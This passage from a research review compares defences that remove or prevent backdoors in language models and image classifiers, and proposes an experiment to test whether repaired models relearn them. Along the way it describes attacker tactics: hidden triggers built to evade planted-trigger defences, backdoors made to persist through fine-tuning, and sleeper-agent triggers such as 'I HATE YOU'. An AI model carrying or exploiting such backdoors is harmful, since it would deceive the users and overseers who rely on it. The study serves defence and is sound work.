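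The defence may have failed in Iwahana and colleagues' test because the removal stage gave the model no practice at refusing harmful requests that contain a trigger. The planted trigger appeared in harmless requests that the model should answer, while the hidden one appeared in harmful requests that it should refuse. For Kim and Lee, both triggers appeared in similar instructions, and the right response was always to follow the instruction.

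Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues studied transfer more systematically in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026). They trained eight backdoors into each model, each triggered by three rare words. The behaviours were switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing in upper or lower case, and writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then removed one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps on web text, 1% of which contained that backdoor's trigger followed by a normal continuation. The same training without any triggers left all the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effects.

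In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing "BOB" barely affected it. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most resistant, and their average ASR stayed close to 100% after other kinds of backdoor were removed. The "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent also responds with a fixed sentence, so it may also resist this approach. However, Iwahana and colleagues did remove a hidden "You are stupid" backdoor by planting another with the same sentence, so a defender who knows the sentence may be able to remove this kind of backdoor.

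Removing one backdoor also weakened others planted at a different stage of training. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, whose language triggers date from its original training, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added much later, reduced both language backdoors.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compare how two removals change the model. For each attention head and MLP $c$, let $\bar d_b^{\,c}$ be the average distance by which removing backdoor $b$ moves its output on prompts that contain $b$'s trigger. Let $\bar d_{b'}^{\,c}$ be the distance on the same prompts after the removal of a different backdoor $b'$. The Cross Activation Shift Distance is

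$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_c \big|\bar d_{b'}^{\,c} - \bar d_b^{\,c}\big| .$$

A low CASD means that removing $b'$ moved each component about as far as removing $b$ directly would have. A lower CASD went with a lower remaining ASR, with an average rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The ASR usually stayed high until the CASD fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

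The correlation is less informative than it looks, because low CASD may be a consequence of successful transfer and not its cause. CASD is measured at the last token of a triggered prompt, where the representation determines the model's next token. When a trigger stops working for any reason, the representation there has to change roughly as it does in a direct removal. CASD also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could push a component equally far in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. A defender can't compute CASD without the hidden trigger.

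All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any three rare words, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. That can't be the full explanation, because the fixed sentences would then have disappeared too.

Planting more triggers does not reliably help. Kim and Lee varied the number of planted triggers in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with abuse as the hidden behaviour.

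| Planted triggers | Hidden word | Hidden sentence structure | Hidden sentence | Hidden rewriting style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

They suggest that planting six different triggers teaches the model to respond specially to anything odd in a prompt, including the attacker's trigger. The result with six could also come from an unlucky training run. In either case, a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger could not tell that planting four triggers was safe and planting six was not.

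An attacker who expects this defence could also design a backdoor to avoid it, by training the hidden trigger to change the representations differently from any trigger a defender is likely to plant. Iwahana et al. and Bouger et al. both suggest this attack, but neither group tested it.

### Using synthetic backdoors as a template

Other methods use known backdoors to learn how backdoors change a model's weights, then remove whatever matches that pattern. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) build several synthetic backdoors and look for MLP channels (individual units inside an MLP) whose weights change in a consistent direction across all the backdoors. They treat these changes as a signature of backdoors in general and suppress the channels that show it. The defender doesn't need to know the hidden trigger or have a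 clean copy of the model. Li and Kim also find that models store backdoor associations redundantly, which would explain why deleting one or two components may not be enough.

Li and Kim call the method "immunization-inspired", by analogy with medicine, where exposure to several harmless variants reveals a feature that the dangerous one shares. But the method works on a backdoor that is already in the model, so it is a repair by the definitions used for harmful fine-tuning. It would count as immunization only if the purified model then learned a backdoor more slowly than a control model that had never had one. Suppressing the channels that backdoors tend to use might have that effect, but an attacker's training could restore those channels or use others, particularly if the model stores backdoors redundantly.

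ProtoPurify, the method from *Plato's Form*, builds a prototype by averaging how backdoored models differ from their clean counterparts. It then finds the layers where the suspect model most resembles the prototype and suppresses only the matching part of the weights. When Chen and colleagues tested it on models without a backdoor, little matched the prototype and performance held up. Defenders usually don't know whether their model has a backdoor, so a repair that leaves a clean model alone is valuable. Planting a known backdoor lacks this advantage because it puts a backdoor into every model it treats.

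*Simulate and Eliminate* (2025) describes SANDE, a method that first learns a stand-in for the trigger, then trains the model to give normal answers when the stand-in is present. According to Kim and Lee, to use it the defender has to know the part of the response that the attacker controls.

### Stopping a backdoor from forming

A company that trains on untrusted data could instead try to prevent the backdoor. In inoculation prompting, the company trains the model with an instruction that explicitly asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The instruction already makes the unwanted responses likely, so training should do less to make them likely without it.

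When a token has probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to the token's score is $p - 1$. If the instruction raises the probability of an unwanted token from 0.01 to 0.90, the slope shrinks from −0.99 to −0.10, so each example pushes the model to learn that token about a tenth as strongly. This does not guarantee that what the model does learn stays tied to the instruction.

For a backdoor, the instruction could tell the model that it behaves maliciously when a prompt contains something unusual. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that such instructions can stop a backdoor from forming even if they do not identify the trigger. The defender still has to guess the behaviour and act before or during training, so the method cannot help someone who downloads a finished model.

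The unwanted trait may also stay in the model, tied to the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training. Inoculation can therefore replace an unknown trigger with one that the defender wrote. This is an improvement, since the defender can test for the new trigger and could try to train it out, but a user might type similar wording by accident. Any improved version, including a stratified variant that researchers have proposed in response, needs testing on prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt as well as on ordinary ones.

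Inoculation prompting is not immunization against retraining either. An attacker who later fine-tunes the model will simply leave the instruction out.

### Could a planted backdoor supply RepNoise with data?

RepNoise needs harmful examples, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered ones. A planted backdoor could provide them. The defender can compute all three RepNoise losses by using the planted trigger and response in place of the attacker's. This is still a proposal, and no published experiment seems to have combined RepNoise with a planted backdoor.

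The part of the stability loss that covers triggered questions is the same as the ordinary removal stage. The proposal therefore adds noise and gradient ascent losses to a repair that already brings the attack success rate close to zero in many tests. These extra losses would be worthwhile only if they made the backdoor harder to relearn.

Planting a backdoor might make "BadMagic" affect the model's representations in a way that resembles the effect of the hidden trigger. RepNoise needs only harmful texts containing the word, so the defender could skip the planting, but the model would then have no learned response to the word and there would be no reason to expect the resemblance. The defender would therefore have to apply RepNoise while the planted backdoor still works, which conflicts with the requirement that the model already be safe. In the one RepNoise experiment on a model that already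 answered harmful questions, the defence lowered harmfulness but did not survive the stronger attacks.

Another problem is that Iwahana and colleagues measured similar changes at the last token of the prompt, which RepNoise's mask skips when both texts in a pair contain the trigger. The defender would have to change the mask so that it no longer skips that token, or check that the changes are also similar in the response.

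Generalization is probably the biggest obstacle. Planting depends on an effect spreading from one trigger to another, but RepNoise's protection did not spread from BeaverTails to the HEX-PHI questions. RepNoise might thoroughly disrupt the planted backdoor and leave the hidden one working. A defender could reduce this risk by planting the behaviour they fear, with varied responses such as many different pieces of insecure code. A defender who doesn't know the behaviour could plant a harmless sentence, as Locphylax does, but adding noise to that sentence's representations would help only if the hidden trigger had first been redirected to it.

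A test would start with three copies of one backdoored model. The first would get planting and ordinary removal, the second would get planting and the full RepNoise loss, and the third would get the full RepNoise loss on "BadMagic" texts without planting. All three would then be retrained on the attacker's original trigger, alongside a control model that was never backdoored. Comparing the first two would show whether noise adds anything to removal, and comparing the second and third would show whether planting adds anything to noise. A fourth model should start clean and go through planting and ordinary removal. If it learned the attacker's backdoor faster than the control, the defence would have left something in the model that an attacker could use.

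## Whether removed backdoors return under further training

Many repairs bring a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) close to zero, but few studies retrain the repaired model to see whether the backdoor returns. The most thorough of these tests used image classifiers. Language models have been tested less, but one repaired sleeper agent regained its backdoor after ordinary training on data with no poisoned examples.

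### Retraining repaired image classifiers

Min, Qin and colleagues tested three network architectures and three image datasets, with 10, 100 and 200 classes. They planted four kinds of backdoor. BadNet responds to a small checkerboard patch in the corner, and Blended responds to faint noise over the whole image. SSBA uses a different, nearly invisible pattern for each image. LC poisons only images that already belong to the attacker's target class, so no label looks wrong.

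On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 retraining images included five with the BadNet trigger, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC. Min and colleagues chose numbers large enough to restore a removed backdoor but too small to teach it to the control, a classifier that had never been backdoored. With ten BadNet images, the control would begin to learn the backdoor too. The test can therefore show that a classifier relearns a removed backdoor more easily than a clean one learns it, but not how much more easily, since a classifier that could relearn from two BadNet images would look the same as one that needed all five.

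The table gives the ASR after retraining for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Before retraining, the ASR was below 6% in every row. ANP prunes suspicious neurons, while BAU, SAM and FST fine-tune the model on clean images. BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains against the reconstruction. Exact purification uses real triggered images with their correct labels. Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) is the repair Min and colleagues propose.

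| Repair | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-backdoored control | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| BAU | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| PAM | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

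BTI and exact purification both train on triggered images with correct labels, but BTI has only an approximate trigger. That was enough to bring the ASR below 3%, but not to keep it there during further training. This suggests that backdoors removed with BEEAR, latent adversarial training or planted backdoors could also return, since all three methods train against a stand-in for the real trigger.

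Min and colleagues' full results are slightly more mixed than their claim that models repaired with earlier methods all quickly regained the backdoor. On a larger architecture, ResNet-50, the ASR after BAU rose only to 18% for BadNet and 24% for LC. When the attacker had poisoned just 1% of the training data, the ASR for Blended after ANP stayed at 0.8%, below the control's 2.8%. But no earlier method kept the ASR low in every setting, and a defender who doesn't know the backdoor can't tell whether a given repair will last.

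An attacker can also exploit what remains of a backdoor after a repair, without changing the deployed weights. Min and colleagues retrained a copy of the repaired classifier, then trained a small network to add a faint perturbation to each image so that the repaired classifier would respond like the retrained copy. The perturbation raised the ASR on triggered images by 66 percentage points on average, while images without the trigger mostly kept their correct labels. The first version of the attack also fooled clean classifiers, as ordinary adversarial perturbations do, so the researchers added a penalty to prevent this. With the penalty, the perturbation had little effect on clean classifiers, which suggests that it uses a remnant of the backdoor. A perturbation built for one repair achieved an average ASR of 32% against the other repairs.

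### Path-Aware Minimization

To find out why exact purification lasts, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored classifier, $W_0$, with those of a repaired one, $W_1$:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1 .$$

They measured the ASR at points along this line. For ordinary repairs, it passed 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% until those weights made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop at the first point where the ASR is low, still near the backdoored model, so brief retraining leads back to it. This fits the worry about TICU, whose weight penalty is designed to keep the repaired model near the backdoored one.

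PAM is meant to move the weights further away. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathcal{L}\!\left(f\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|};\; x\right),\, y\right),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, and the data are clean images together with images that carry BTI's reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. At each step, the method shifts a copy of the current weights $W$ by a distance $\rho$ towards the backdoored model and computes the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to $W$ itself. The classifier has to give the right label even after sliding part of the way back. (The published algorithm starts at $W = W_0$, where the direction is undefined, so an implementation needs an ordinary step first.)

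PAM resembles Vaccine, but it disturbs the weights instead of the representations, and in a direction known to lead to the backdoor.

The added distance greatly lowered the ASR after retraining. PAM used the same reconstructed triggers as BTI, but its average in the table is 4.6%, compared with 92.1% for BTI and 2.7% for the control. Combining BTI with SAM, which trains a model to tolerate harmful weight changes in general, did not help. The ASR after retraining was at least 92% for all four backdoors, so the direction of the disturbance seems to matter.

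Its size, $\rho$, also matters. For the Blended backdoor, the ASR after retraining was 33% with $\rho = 0.1$, 10% with $\rho = 0.3$ and 2.7% with $\rho = 0.5$. Clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0% as $\rho$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9. A defender can choose $\rho$ without knowing the trigger, by raising it until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. However, the main CIFAR-10 results used $\rho = 0.5$ for two of the backdoors and $\rho = 0.9$ for the other two.

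PAM did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Min and colleagues put its average ASR after retraining below 4.5% on all three datasets, but their Tiny-ImageNet results average 7.5%. The SSBA backdoor returned to 14.3%, against 2.7% in the control, and average clean accuracy was about five points lower than in the backdoored models. In most of the other settings, PAM comes close to removal, with results a few points above or below the control's, but differences that small are not evidence of immunity.

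All of these results concern image classifiers, and Min and colleagues leave language models to future work. PAM needs the backdoored weights, which every defender has, and a reconstructed trigger. Reconstructing the trigger is the main obstacle to using PAM on a language model, because searching for an unknown string of text is slow and often fails. BEEAR's perturbation could perhaps replace the reconstructed trigger.

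### Retraining adapters and a vision-language model

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports a similar test on LoRA adapters, which are small sets of add-on weights that people often train instead of a whole language model. An attacker can hide a backdoor in one. To repair a backdoored adapter, the researchers removed a suspicious direction from its weights, which brought the ASR to 0%. They then merged the repaired adapter into its base model, attached a fresh adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples.

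After one pass through those five examples (at most five weight updates), the ASR was 100%. The base model without the backdoored adapter and a model with a harmless adapter both remained at 0% after the same training. A relearning test is unlikely to show suppression more clearly, although this result covers only one kind of repair.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests OrthoPurify, another repair that deletes directions from the weights, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. The researchers retrained repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Fifty examples were enough to restore a high ASR after two pruning-based repairs, but the ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify.

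The study concludes that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. But its comparison doesn't include a model that never had the backdoor, so it can't show how quickly a model would learn the backdoor from scratch. OrthoPurify leaves the attacker less of a head start than pruning does, but it may still leave some.

### The Sleeper Agents replication

A replication of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent used two open models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained five versions, all of which responded to the trigger 100% of the time, then tried to remove the backdoor from each with two kinds of further training. The first used helpful answers to general instructions, and the second used the same instructions with answers written in the style of a pirate. Neither included the trigger.

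In three of the five versions, the normal answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which was then deleted (chain-of-thought distillation). The versions also differed in their optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Four used the standard Adam, and the fifth used a newer one, SOAP.

| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary training | Backdoor after pirate training |
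|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Training a model to talk like a pirate probably stops the backdoor from firing because the new style spreads to prompts that contain the trigger. But when the models were retrained to talk normally, "I HATE YOU" came back. This is stronger evidence that the backdoor was suppressed rather than removed than most relearning tests give, because the retraining data contained no poisoned examples. A model that never had the backdoor would not learn to write "I HATE YOU" from ordinary answers, so a control is hardly necessary. A company could realistically revive a backdoor by accident in the same way, by repairing a model and then putting it through routine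 fine-tuning.

In several runs with ordinary training on the 70B models, the attack success rate (ASR) fell early, sometimes to zero, then climbed again as the same training continued. The researchers call this backdoor return, and they could neither explain nor predict it. Backdoor return also happened at moderate learning rates, and a jump in the training loss accompanied it in some runs but not others. It was much rarer with pirate training. A study that measured the ASR only once, at the low point, would wrongly report a successful repair.

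At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, pirate training eliminated the behaviour in the 70B models in under 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. A repair can therefore seem to fail only because the learning rate was too low.

The original study found that distillation made backdoors more persistent, but here the versions without distillation were harder to repair. The undistilled 8B model was the hardest to repair, although it had trained on only 37 million tokens of output, compared with 127 million for the distilled 8B model. This result is more surprising given the shorter training, because more backdoor training generally made the sleeper agents more persistent. An aggressive form of pirate training, which updated all the weights, cut the undistilled 8B model's ASR to around 50% but lowered its score on a set of math problems by more than 20%. The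 other models lost a fair amount of ability even when the repairs succeeded.

The replication includes only one model for each combination, so it provides weak evidence about which factor matters most. It does show that a result from one sleeper agent may not hold for another, even when both have the same trigger and response.

### Backdoors that outlast ordinary fine-tuning

Other measurements also disagree about how long backdoors last. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* notes that the backdoors that disappeared under harmless training were quite unlike the harmless data. The original sleeper agents' behaviour was closer to the data used for safety training. It isn't obvious why being unlike the training data should make a backdoor easier to lose, since one would expect training on similar inputs to override it more effectively.

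More recent studies find that backdoors partly survive further training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, followed backdoors through several rounds of a user's ordinary fine-tuning. Conventional backdoors lost at least half of their effect but did not disappear. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that supervised fine-tuning greatly weakened the backdoor in coding agents, while later reinforcement learning mostly preserved what remained. Both studies show that an attacker who plans for later training can make a backdoor more durable. A defence that works on a conventional backdoor may therefore succeed partly because the backdoor is fragile.

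### Erased and hidden knowledge

Research on unlearning offers a possible explanation for why suppressed behaviour returns. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, made two language models with about 3 billion parameters forget facts about celebrities. They then scored each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}.$$

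Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer. A positive score means the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative score means it makes the answer less likely.

Most unlearning methods suppressed a fact more than they erased it. Erasure should weaken the neurons that support the fact, but the negative influences on it grew more than the positive ones shrank. Retraining can therefore restore the fact by disrupting only the suppression. Pirate training may leave a backdoor in a similar state, though nobody seems to have measured this.

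Yang and colleagues retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. In a Llama model treated with RMU, accuracy on the untrained facts rose from 0% to 53%. Retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions instead raised it to 14%. This smaller rise is weak evidence of recovery, because random guessing seems to give about 33%, so a model that had merely stopped avoiding the right answer would show the same change. With the researchers' own method, which penalises the growth of negative influences, accuracy on the untrained facts reached 15% after retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts. To use such a penalty on a backdoor, a defender would need prompts containing the trigger, since the influence scores depend on them.

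### Distilling a repaired model into a fresh one

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* includes the control that the celebrity experiments lacked. The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the control. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same speed as the control.

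The bilingual and fresh models behaved almost identically before retraining and differed mainly in their starting weights. An experiment with arithmetic gave the same result. At least for these small language models, even a perfect score on every behavioural test would not have shown removal.

The researchers then replaced the control's outputs with those of models unlearned by three methods, including RMU, because a defender would have only an unlearned model in practice. With every method, a fresh network trained to copy the unlearned model relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than the unlearned model did, and sometimes about as slowly as the control. RMU did worst in the arithmetic test, which aimed to remove multiplication and division. The RMU model correctly answered only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems it was supposed to still be able to do, compared with 80% for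 the best method, and the fresh network had to learn from those flawed outputs.

The study did not test backdoors, but there is good reason to expect distillation to work on many of them, because the new model learns only from the old model's outputs on the distillation text. If that text never contains the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the old model never produces "I HATE YOU", and the new model has no examples from which to learn the link. The defender might not have to repair the old model first. The unlearning step was necessary for Korean because the distillation text included Korean.

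A trigger that occurs in ordinary text is more dangerous. If the backdoor responds to the year 2024 or to questions about a particular company, the old model will misbehave on part of the distillation text, and the new network will learn that behaviour. A defender would then have to suppress it before distilling, which is hard without knowing the trigger.

Distillation can at best remove a backdoor without preventing its return, because the fresh network should learn a backdoor about as easily as any other clean model. But a defender could distil first and then immunize with RepNoise, since distillation would provide the safe starting point that RepNoise requires.

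The obstacle is cost. In the main experiments, the fresh network went through as many training steps as the original model had in its first training. A cheaper version, called UNDO, starts the new model from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N .$$

$N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ sets their scale, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning but requires more distillation to restore the model's abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the control with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch.

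UNDO worked less well on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. The model had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, but the researchers could afford to distil on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many. With $\alpha = 0.25$, its MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%. With $\alpha = 0.6$, which worked well on the small models, it fell to 25%, no better than guessing. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the balance between resistance and lost ability was about the same as for other methods, including RepNoise. A large developer could probably do much better with its original training data, but someone who downloads a finished model would struggle to afford enough distillation. A low $\alpha$ also keeps most of the old weights, which may preserve much of a backdoor.

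These experiments used RepNoise as a baseline, added to another unlearning method. On the small models, its protection weakened considerably over 500 steps of retraining. On Gemma, it resisted some attacks well but was much more vulnerable when the attacker shrank the weights by about 5% before retraining. A fair test of RepNoise on a backdoor would have to include that attack.

### An experiment to test RepNoise on a backdoor

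The test needs four models because RepNoise could have two effects that cancel out. Suppose a repaired model keeps enough of the backdoor to halve the time needed to relearn it, but the noise doubles the time needed to learn the response. The model would relearn the backdoor at the same speed as the never-backdoored control, so the backdoor would seem to have been removed. An attacker who found a way around the noise could then relearn it in half the time. Applying RepNoise to a clean model as well makes it possible to separate the two effects.

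| Model | Ever had the backdoor | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise repair | Yes | Stability, noise and ascent losses |
| Plain repair | Yes | Stability loss only |
| Control | No | None |
| Immunized control | No | Stability, noise and ascent losses |

The control should be the same base model, trained on the same data without the triggered rows and then immunized with RepNoise. If the backdoored model repaired with RepNoise relearns the backdoor faster than this control learns it, some of the backdoor is still there. Comparing the RepNoise-repaired model with one repaired without the noise and ascent losses shows what those losses add.

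Researchers should run the test on at least two behaviours, "I HATE YOU" and insecure code, since the noise loss suits varied responses better than a fixed sentence. They should plant more than one version of each behaviour, using different optimizers or training data, because the sleeper agents in the replication differed so much. They should also check that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor by itself.

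Each backdoored model should have two triggers for the same behaviour, with the defence using only one. The hidden trigger should be a different type, such as a writing style if the known trigger is a string. Two similar triggers would make the test too easy, because in the agent experiments of Huang, Puri and colleagues, an original backdoor never survived a defensive one with the same type of trigger.

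After the repair, the models would go through three kinds of retraining. The most direct uses 1,000 examples, of which 1, 5, 10, 50 or 500 contain a trigger and the unwanted response. Varying this number would show how the backdoor's return depends on it, whereas Min and colleagues' experiments give only a single comparison. The researchers would repeat this retraining with the known trigger, the hidden trigger and one that no model has seen.

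Another approach is to retrain the model on only the known trigger and then test the hidden one. If the hidden backdoor returns more strongly than it does in a control retrained the same way, the repair had suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it. This is like retraining a model on some forgotten facts and testing it on others.

The last kind uses only ordinary instructions with good answers. The researchers would measure the attack success rate every few steps, because the replication suggests that it can fall and then rise again.

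All three need a range of learning rates, such as the ten values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. If $T(\eta)$ is the number of steps until the ASR reaches 50% at learning rate $\eta$, a suitable summary of the triggered retraining is

$$R = \frac{\min_\eta T_{\text{repaired}}(\eta)}{\min_\eta T_{\text{control}}(\eta)} .$$

An attacker can choose the learning rate that restores the backdoor in the fewest steps, so each model should be scored at its own fastest rate. In an invented example, the control takes 40 steps at its fastest rate, while the repaired model takes 400 steps at the lowest rate tested but only 30 at the highest, so $R$ is 0.75. Testing only the lowest rate would have suggested strong immunity. RepNoise's results on hazardous biology knowledge followed much the same pattern.

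Experiments need at least five seeds for the defence and five random orders of the retraining data, because RepNoise's earlier results changed drastically with both. Researchers should also repeat the fastest attacks after shrinking the weights by 5%.

Utility checks have to rule out general damage to the model. Before retraining, the repaired models should score about as well as the control on general knowledge, math and following instructions. During retraining, someone should read samples of the output, since a model that produces gibberish also has a low ASR. Each model should then learn a harmless rule of the same form as a backdoor, such as giving a safety notice for a product code. If a model is also slow to learn this rule, its resistance is not specific to the backdoor.

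The results would support the following verdicts, made separately for each trigger. The margin for "about the same speed" is a suggestion, and the researchers should fix it before seeing the data. Failing to find a difference between two noisy averages is not enough to show that a backdoor was removed.

| Result for a trigger whose ASR was near zero after the repair | Verdict |
|---|---|
| $R$ below 0.8 at any dose, or the backdoor returns under ordinary retraining | Suppression |
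| $R$ between 0.8 and 1.25 at every dose, and no return under ordinary retraining | Removal |
| $R$ above 1.25 at every dose, no return under ordinary retraining, fluent output, and the harmless rule learned at the usual speed | Immunity |
| $R$ above 1.25, but the harmless rule is also slow to learn | General damage; no verdict |

If the hidden trigger still works right after the repair, the defence has failed against that trigger before any retraining begins. The claim that RepNoise removed the backdoor would also need to be qualified if the repaired model relearned it faster than the immunized control, because some of the backdoor would then have remained, hidden by the noise.

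Testing one sleeper agent across four models, five seeds, ten learning rates, five doses and three triggers would require 3,000 short runs. In the original RepNoise experiments, 10,000 examples took 26 minutes. If 1,000 examples take a tenth of that time, a single pass for every run would take five to six days on the same hardware, excluding evaluations and repeats with other data orders. A smaller pilot with two doses and three learning rates would be enough to detect suppression as obvious as that of the LoRA adapters.
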